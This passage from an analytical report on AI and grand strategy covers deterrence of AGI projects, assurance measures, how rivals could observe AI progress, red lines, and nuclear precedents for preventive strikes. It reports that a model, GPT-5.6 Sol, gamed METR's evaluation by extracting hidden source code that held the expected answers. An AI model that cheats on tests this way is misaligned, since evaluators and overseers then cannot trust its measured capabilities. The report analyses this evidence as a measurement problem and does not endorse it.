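CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* makes a simpler case for American restraint. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat because nuclear deterrence already keeps the United States secure. An American government that believed this would have little reason to attack. To show the same restraint, Chinese leaders would need equal confidence in their own smaller arsenal, which they have more reason to doubt.

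In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the harder case where the United States does gain a decisive advantage. They ask how it could convince rivals beforehand that it would not "trample" them, meaning use that advantage to threaten their survival. They see two obstacles that ordinary diplomacy doesn't face. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and current ones may want more once they have such power.

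They give a threshold for the second obstacle. Let c be the rival's cost of a preventive war and V its loss if it is trampled. Let p be the chance that a leader who is restrained now becomes aggressive later. The rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V.

If c is 30 and V is 100, a rival that is certain the leader will gain the advantage will tolerate up to a 30 per cent chance that the leader changes its mind. If the rival thinks the leader is only 40 per cent likely to gain the advantage, it will tolerate up to 75 per cent (0.30/0.40). This is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. A promise also needs to hold only until the rival catches up.

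A leading state can't show good faith by spending money. Suppose a war would cost it 30, and a payment now would persuade its rival not to attack. A restrained state would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive state that values dominance at 100 would pay up to 130, since it would avoid the war and gain dominance. The rival learns nothing from the payment, because an aggressive state would pay any amount that a restrained one would.

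A deposit that the state loses only if it breaks its promise works better. If the deposit is 20, the aggressive state still gains 80 by trampling its rival, but if it is more than 100, the state does better by keeping its promise. It is difficult to find something that would still be worth that much to a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest consider several measures and regard the last three as speculative.

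| Measure | How it would reassure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI models are trained to follow | Models would refuse to help trample another country | Users can often get round such rules, and anyone who has the model can cheaply remove them |
| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Breaking the promise would cost more politically | Under one earlier bill's definition, an AI-enabled strike lasting less than a week might not count |
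| Give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes | Fewer AI-derived weapons could stay hidden from legislators | The change might suggest that such weapons are close |
| Keep many American AI chips in a country the United States doesn't control, and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | A state with a decisive advantage might take them back or no longer need them |
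| Build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Those weapons would be useless for a first strike | They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and either side might deceive their sensors |
| Cut power to important American military data centres automatically after an American first strike | The punishment would not depend on anyone's courage | A false signal could cripple the United States |

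Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and holding regular talks to renew the assurances as governments change. They expect any single measure to be inadequate but think that several together might be enough when rivals are uncertain. The near-term measures would probably fail in the hardest case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain the advantage and wants to use it against them. The speculative measures might do better, but Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

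Keeping chips abroad also leaves them exposed, but the owner chooses which country holds them. A neutral host would have less reason than a rival to destroy the chips early, and the United States could keep using them in the meantime. This may be the most useful link between assurance and the question of how easy data centres should be to destroy, even if nobody places enough chips abroad to restrain a state with a decisive advantage.

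### Which posture suits which future?

Whether AI projects should be easy or hard to destroy depends on how quickly a lead in AI could become decisive. On a fast route this would take months, too little time for a rival to catch up or build defences. On a slow route it would take years. The table assumes that both countries make the same choice.

| | Slow route to decisive advantage | Fast route to decisive advantage |
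|---|---|---|
| **Projects exposed** | Fairly stable. A rival has time to catch up, so it gains little by attacking. The data centres are still easy targets if a war starts for another reason. | Stable only if the threat of sabotage stops the bid. If it doesn't, the rival is under pressure to attack at once. |
| **Projects protected** | The most stable case. An attack would probably fail, and a rival that waits loses little. | Unstable until the protection is finished. After that, the rival can do little except rely on the leader's restraint. |

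If C is 30, L is 100, and an attack would remove 80 per cent of the danger from an exposed project but only 35 per cent from a protected one, the threshold C/(sL) is about 0.38 for the exposed project and 0.86 for the protected one. If the rival puts the leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage on the slow route at 10 per cent, which is below both thresholds, it has no reason to attack in either case, and protection adds a margin for error.

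Suppose the chance is 50 per cent on the fast route. The rival should attack the exposed project unless the developer holds back enough to bring the chance below 38 per cent, which is what MAIM is supposed to achieve. At 50 per cent, the protected project is not worth attacking, but its protection takes time to build. During that time, the share of the danger that an attack would remove falls from 80 per cent towards 35. Attacking stops being worthwhile once that share drops below 60 per cent, so the rival would have to attack before then.

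If only one country protects its AI projects, its rival's projects remain open to attack and the rival can't threaten sabotage in return. The rival's leaders would be like a Cold War government whose bombers sat in the open while the enemy's were in shelters. They could still threaten nuclear retaliation, but the threat would be hard to believe for anything less than a national emergency.

Nobody knows how quickly a lead in AI would bring a large advantage. Mazarr expects it to happen slowly, partly because he thinks many of the benefits of superintelligence will take years of testing and manufacturing. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar argument about war. It argues that armies adapt to what their enemies do, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win, so the advantage of moving first is smaller than people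 expect. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think AI research done by AI could produce a lead that lasts for years or indefinitely.

Leaders will act on whichever view they hold. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' beliefs about AGI's first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI but undermine stability.

Some protection makes sense on both the slow and the fast route. Better computer security, guards for staff and copies of important models all make theft or a small attack less likely to succeed, and a rival could infer little from them about a bid for dominance. Deep bunkers are harder to justify because they are mostly unnecessary on the slow route, and on the fast route a rival would notice the construction years before it was finished.

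Timing matters more for dispersal and spare capacity. A government that spreads out its data centres while its rival still thinks AGI is distant runs little risk, because the chance of a decisive advantage is well below the threshold even for an exposed project. Starting the same work after the rival has become alarmed could provoke an attack. The argument for Rideout is therefore strongest early, when leaders may feel least need to pay for it.

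## Could a state tell that its rival was about to reach AGI?

Before a government can decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, it has to judge how close the project is to success. Cold War governments had an easier task, because satellites could photograph the other side's forces and new missiles needed test flights, which the other side could track, before entering service.

Some of that clarity was a side effect of decisions made for reasons other than openness. In a chapter of RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare long-range missiles with the rockets that launch satellites. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed both in the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos at remote sites to survive an attack, but kept the space rockets above ground and designed them for heavier loads. From then on, a photograph was enough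 to tell them apart.

A photograph of a data centre can't show what the AI model trained there can do, because the building looks the same whether the model drafts emails or helps design its successor.

### What a rival can see from outside

Large AI projects leave traces because they need advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres, which take months to build and draw enormous amounts of power. In the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold calls computing power, chips and data centres the "big three" signs on which MAIM mainly relies. But progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from less data, which spies would find much harder to see.

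Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek said it had spent far less than American companies had on comparable models, and credited this partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. An analyst who had counted only China's data centres would have underestimated DeepSeek.

A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival's spies to detect it and its government to respond. Chinese intelligence would have to follow at least a dozen American companies, some with several sites. Arnold still thinks China has the easier job, because American companies guard their secrets badly and an open society is easier to infiltrate. American analysts can study the many models that Chinese firms publish, but can learn little from them about the next ones. A government could also spread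 false reports that its AI was behind.

In their AI Frontiers reply, Hendrycks and Khoja blame such problems on the race itself and expect espionage to provide much of the missing information at first, with inspections supplementing it later. Such espionage depends on companies' security remaining lax. A government that believed its AI projects were in danger would tighten security, so its rival would lose information about them when it needed it most. Arnold adds that spying may worsen relations, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work too.

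### What insiders could tell in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, let the evaluation organisation METR spend 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters to a rival state because an intelligence explosion would begin with such a speed-up. METR reported its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

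METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

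METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research. A foreign government that watched only Anthropic's chips and data centres would therefore have missed the main cause.

Anthropic's public models would have shown a rival state only part of the company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that finished training between July and October and that Anthropic had not released. The document accompanying Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the speed-up at 1.7, while METR's estimate, which included the unreleased models, was 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed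 apart from a single jump.

People with access to the evidence also found it hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for individuals does not mean an equal speed-up for the company. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. METR found nothing that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report on these risks, finding that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey revealed little about the overall risk.

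Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would give its own account of where it stood within weeks. If a company and its invited evaluators need weeks to decide whether it has crossed its own threshold, a rival's intelligence service will do worse.

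Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A government that wanted to reassure a rival would face the same problem, because the best evidence of how close a project is to AGI may also show how to build it.

### Measurements that run out

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

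| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

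METR's tasks are too short to measure the best models. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or longer. If a model solves even the hardest tasks, there are no failures from which to calculate an upper limit on its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

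Adding longer tasks would fix the test's ceiling, but the test would still differ from a real job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed on them was too small and unrepresentative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on the METR chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of their in-house AI use. He finds that the companies' AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Anthropic has not released comparable records.

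METR has also tried measuring AI research in money, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI improves a system more cheaply than a person would. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each one per cent gain. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

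A doubled pace of improvement and a budget of $3,300 can both be accurate, since they describe different models doing different work. Still, an intelligence analyst who plans for the worst can cite 270 hours and a threefold speed-up, while one who doubts the danger can cite 11 hours and the records from OpenAI and Google.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government can attack a project that was nowhere near AGI, or leave alone one that was about to succeed. In Arnold's example of the first mistake, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and orders sabotage, but the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. In his example of the second, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China builds superintelligence first.

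Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is within a year of AGI. It watches for a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in chip purchases. The sign appears in 80 per cent of the cases in which a rival really is close, but also in 10 per cent of the cases in which it isn't. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

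(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30.

Out of 2,000 such cases, the rival would be close in 100 and not close in 1,900. The sign would give 80 true alarms and 190 false ones. More than two-thirds of the alarms would be false because the rival is not close in 19 times as many cases as it is close. If the sign did not appear, the chance that the rival was close would drop to about 1 per cent.

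As in Schelling's warning systems, fewer false alarms mean more missed cases. The table compares three settings. It assumes that an attack always works and that a government loses 100 if it fails to stop a rival from reaching AGI. A government that never attacks therefore loses 5 per case on average.

| Setting | Real cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 1,900) | Chance that an alarm is real | Average loss if an attack costs 30 | Average loss if an attack costs 10 |
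|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 570 | 14% | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 80 | 190 | 30% | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Strict | 50 | 38 | 57% | 3.8 | 2.9 |

If an attack itself means a loss of 30 for the attacker, only the strict setting does better than never attacking, although it misses half of the real cases. If that loss is 10, every setting does better than never attacking, and the middle one is best. A sensible government can therefore be tempted to act on alarms that are usually false when sabotage would bring it little loss. Even if the sabotage removes only half of the danger, the middle setting still does better than never attacking, with an average loss of about 4.4.

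A second warning sign helps if it is independent of the first. If both had the same error rates and both appeared, 64 true alarms and 19 false ones would remain, and the chance that the rival was close would rise to 77 per cent. But chip purchases, new power lines and construction are not independent signs, because a national cloud service would explain all three. One source inside the company may therefore be more useful than several satellite images.

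The calculation also relies on guesses for both error rates, because nobody has seen a country reach AGI. A radar crew, by contrast, can fly aircraft past its radar and count how many it misses. If the sign appeared in 20 per cent of harmless cases instead of 10, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 30 to 17 per cent. The starting estimate matters as much. Chinese analysts who read METR's findings about Anthropic might raise their starting estimate from 5 to 20 per cent, and after the same purchase of chips there would be a 67 per cent chance, by their calculation, that the Americans were close.

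Arnold also describes a form of the reciprocal fear that Schelling analysed, in which a state expects its rival to attack it on the mere suspicion that it is close to AGI, and so decides to attack first. This can happen even if neither state has made real progress.

### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks governments should try to shorten the period in which such mistakes are possible. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in the RAND volume, she argues that the danger lies less in AGI than in the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before it. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state arms for its own protection and its rival, unable to tell that the purpose is defensive, assumes the worst and arms too. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and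 went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding, because it could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead. Governments and companies could run their own simulations using shared assumptions and formats, while keeping control of their systems. Rivals might then expect similar consequences from the same move, even if they disagreed about everything else.

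Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signs, and she recommends tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret. Her monitoring methods would also have missed the main cause of the speed-up in METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Anthropic's best models were not public. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and her advice makes more sense for a slow process that governments could speed up than for one that is already accelerating.

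Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, thinks the danger is the speed of the race. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies are also cutting corners. They now give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas they used to hold some models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do. The volume's editors think the choice between Kreps's view and Brundage's may depend on whether competition also discourages openness. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it does, since the company made them to avoid helping other developers.

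A rough calculation shows how the two positions compare. Suppose a slow approach to AGI takes ten years and carries a 0.5 per cent risk each month that a misjudgement starts a war. The total risk is about 45 per cent. If a fast approach takes two years at 2 per cent a month, the total is about 38 per cent, and Kreps is right. At 3 per cent a month it is about 52 per cent, and Brundage is right. Making the approach five times shorter reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk rises less than about fivefold. Neither Kreps nor Brundage estimates that rise.

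### Arms control and the "dead zone"

An agreement with inspections could replace some of the guessing. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about an agreement that limits AI itself. They place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are both so widespread in a country's economy and armed forces that an inspector can't check one without learning secrets about the other.

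Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone. A nuclear power station is a separate site, so an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency learns little there about the host country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who examined an AI model closely enough to judge its capabilities might also learn its algorithms, its training data and how its owner meant to use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an equivalent AI agency fundamentally flawed.

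Vaynman and Volpe would try to make military AI recognisable. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree that AI in weapons must run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, carry a verifiable digital mark, and keep a record of its reasoning that people can follow. Members would supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. They also want the rules in place early. Iran's nuclear weapons programme was harder to hide because the country had accepted safeguards before it tried to develop weapons.

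Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the plan would work only if no state could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought a limited gain, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. They assume that AGI will not give the first state to reach it an overwhelming advantage, but fear of such an advantage is what would lead a rival to attack. They also expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because private companies make them, but Anthropic's unreleased models are a counterexample. A company could also approach AGI with a purely civilian model that carried no military mark. The cartel might reduce false alarms about weapons, but it would do little to show how near a rival was to AGI.

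### What a usable red line would need

A red line has to name something both sides can recognise. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions of AGI "all over the map", ranging from matching human intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to "AGI" would be too vague to influence a rival.

Fully autonomous AI research would be an awkward red line, judging by the evidence from Anthropic. METR learned that the company's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and that little of the work was fully autonomous so far, so Anthropic had not crossed the line. But its pace had already about doubled, mainly because of AI. A rival that waited for full autonomy might find that much of the acceleration had already happened. If it instead drew the line at AI assistance, it would have to treat every leading developer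 as a threat, including those in its own country.

Other candidates have different weaknesses:

| Possible red line | Could a rival see it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above an agreed size | Partly, from chips and power use | It misses better algorithms and catches ordinary commercial models |
| An agreed score on a test of AI research | Only if developers test every model, including internal ones | Models outgrow the tests or cheat on them |
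| AI research without human direction | Only from inside the company | It develops by degrees |
| Refusal to admit agreed inspectors | Yes | The states must first agree on inspections |

The last line has an advantage over the others because anyone can see a refusal on the day it happens. Suppose 80 per cent of developers close to AGI would refuse an inspection, but only 2 per cent of the rest would. With the same starting estimate of 5 per cent, a refusal would mean a 68 per cent chance that the developer was close, compared with 30 per cent for the earlier alarm. The 2 per cent figure is plausible only if inspections don't expose secrets, because otherwise many developers that weren't close would refuse too.

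METR's work at Anthropic is a partial model for such inspections. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, although Anthropic withheld the evidence behind them. Two governments could similarly let inspectors see everything but report only the answers to a few questions agreed beforehand. A rival would not trust a team that the developer had invited, so it would need a say in choosing the inspectors.

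The line would also need a wide margin for error. METR's best estimate was that the pace had doubled, but it thought the pace could have tripled, which is 1.5 times its estimate. With the same margin, two governments that regarded a sixfold speed-up as dangerous would have to draw the line at a measured fourfold speed-up. They would also have to allow for the time inspections take, which was nearly three months in METR's case.

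Finally, leaders must be willing to carry out the response. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND volume, warns that a precise red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, and that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly declined to enforce their own red lines over the past decade. On weak evidence, a leader is more likely to demand an inspection than to order an attack that could start a war. Large training runs and high test scores could therefore trigger inspections, and governments could reserve sabotage for a developer that refused inspection.

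## What do past cases, exercises and governments' conduct show?

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, but several have faced that decision over a rival's nuclear programme, which also threatened to shift power at a date nobody could predict. Their leaders had to guess the quantities in the threshold for preventive attack: the chance that the rival would succeed (q), the cost of attacking (C), the loss if the rival did succeed (L) and the share of the danger that an attack would remove (s).

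### Two attacks the United States decided against

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, only weeks after the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date. The United States then had fewer than 200 atomic bombs, but for several years the Soviet Union could hardly have retaliated against an atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows how seriously officers and officials discussed using this advantage before it disappeared. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

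In NSC 68, a strategy paper of April 1950, Truman's advisers argued against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. They thought many Americans would find it repugnant. They also expected it to fail, because atomic bombs alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

The idea of preventive war came back after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States might deliberately bring on a war before the Soviet threat grew too large. President Eisenhower refused. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. Truman and Eisenhower both held back even though the rival's success was certain, since it already had the bomb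 (a high q), and they expected it to become far more dangerous (a high L).

China's nuclear programme looked like an easier target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then studied the case for an attack and advised against it. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power too little to justify the risks, and he thought bombing the known plants would at best delay China by a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would reconsider if the United States went to war with China for another reason.

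They based this decision on intelligence that turned out to be wrong. In late August, American analysts had judged from satellite photographs that a test site was nearly ready, but they expected no test before the end of the year because they thought China lacked the material for a bomb. China tested one on 16 October. The analysts had been looking for plutonium, but the bomb used uranium from a plant they did not think was producing yet. Robert Johnson's judgement of the stakes held up better. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing, and the United States and China began to cooperate against the Soviet Union.

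### Three programmes that were bombed

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft dropped sixteen bombs on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed the reactor would start up within months and that bombing it after that might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Several of his intelligence chiefs and ministers had opposed the raid.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but after the raid Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme based on enriched uranium. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid. When the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq ten years later, their first target list included two nuclear sites, but United Nations inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

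If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely. To use invented figures, if Iraq had a 20 per cent chance of building a bomb without the raid and a 30 per cent chance after it, s would be −0.5, and no value of q could have justified the attack on these grounds. Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium by 1991, a claim nobody can now test. Iraq's defeat in war and the inspections that followed eventually stopped the programme.

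Syria's reactor at al-Kibar was an unusually good target. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he declined to bomb it because the CIA was highly confident the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, as analysts could not find the other plants such a programme would need. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September and said nothing about it in public for more than a decade, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt it. The attack worked because Syria depended on a single building above ground and on foreign help, and because both governments preferred silence.

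Iran had spread its nuclear programme over several sites and built one of them, Fordow, inside a mountain. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. In March, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The two governments therefore attacked Iran's capability without knowing that it had decided to build a weapon.

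Estimates of the delay differed widely. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put it at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched most of the way to weapons grade. In February 2026, eight months after the first attack, the United States began bombing Iran again.

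None of these three countries had nuclear weapons, and no state has ever destroyed the nuclear programme of a country that did. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, Soviet diplomats asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had been testing bombs for five years by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, as Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases shows, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. The United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, both have nuclear weapons, so the cases in which governments decided to strike a nuclear programme are the least like a confrontation between these two over AI.

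### Sabotage and the delay it bought

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try covert sabotage before bombing, and nuclear history has two well-documented examples. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment at Vemork that made heavy water for German reactor research. Production resumed within months, so American bombers attacked the plant in November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water the following February. Each operation succeeded, but stopping the supply for good took all three. After the war, Allied investigators established that Germany had never come near a bomb.

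Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly wrote, damaged roughly a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, so the Iranians at first took the breakdowns for ordinary faults. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's output of enriched uranium still grew during this period, and that the attack led Iran to find and repair weaknesses. Other analysts think it set Iran back a year or more. Either way, the worm delayed the programme without deterring it, and Iran learned what to defend, as Barnett and Scher expect of AI developers. The worm also gave no warning, because the Iranians did not know at first that they had been attacked.

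### Who considers an attack?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically compared cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or considered doing so, with cases in which no state did. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the state seeking the bomb, if that state was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. This link between hostility and attacks fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on leaders who see conflict as inevitable.

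All three conditions applied to the United States and China in 1963, ten years after their armies had fought in Korea. Kennedy considered an attack, as the study would predict, but none followed. All three also apply today when American leaders look at China's AI programme. When Chinese leaders look at the American programme, the second condition is not met, because the United States is not an autocracy.

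The study is still a weak guide to AI. Some of the attacks it covers happened during wars, such as Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, when the attacker had already incurred much of C. Attacks are also rare, so a handful of governments account for most of the evidence.

### What people choose in exercises

Exercises let researchers put officials and experts in a situation that has never occurred. In its Day After AGI series, RAND ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times and published the results in October 2025. Participants played senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

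In the first turn, participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI. In both turns, participants had to evaluate a technical claim before they could judge the danger.

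Many of their recommendations concerned the United States itself. They often wanted to invest in AI companies and relax energy regulations, and they discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage, but a careful assessment takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, about a fifth of the 12 months in the scenario, even with Anthropic's cooperation.

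Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China. People who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They all worked from the same scenario, and their recommendations differed because they already held different beliefs about AGI.

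That is the most useful result, and it supports Mueller's view that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more than what AGI can do. But it is weak evidence of how often a real government would choose force. Players in an exercise don't put any city at risk, and they may recommend actions they would not authorize in office. China appeared through intelligence reports, so the exercise tested how Americans argue with each other, not how Beijing would respond. Players also knew that China had a plan and a deadline, so they faced much less uncertainty than real officials would.

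RAND has staged other scenarios, including one about humans losing control of an AI and a simulation called Breakwater on instability in the US-China AI rivalry. For its work on AGI, RAND lists gifts made or recommended by donors such as Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and says donors have no influence over the findings. Several of these donors also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI, so they have an interest in scenarios that take AGI seriously, though that is no reason to distrust the results.

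In July 2026 members of Congress took part in an exercise in which an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the American team protected major transport hubs in its second move but left commercial services exposed. The agent then returned to attacking ports and also hit logistics software and the technology firms that connect shippers, carriers and government customers. The exercise was about cyberattacks on supply lines, not AGI, but it shows how easily a defender can overlook private companies. Unlike a written scenario, an AI opponent can respond to each move. But this one had learned from past Chinese cyber incidents and studies of Chinese military doctrine, which contain no example of China facing a rival close to AGI.

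### A report on strikes, and the reply

In early September 2026 the argument moved from specialist papers into the press. In late August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, had published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works there. *Superpowers and AGI* sets out to explain how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges, but takes no position on whether or when it will. It recommends diplomatic channels, tracking what a country needs to build AGI, and an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene against a foreign project.

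Journalists concentrated on the last of these. Wilkins (2026) reports in the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes wrote that a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes reportedly thought a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he called missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues put these options in the same order on their ladder.

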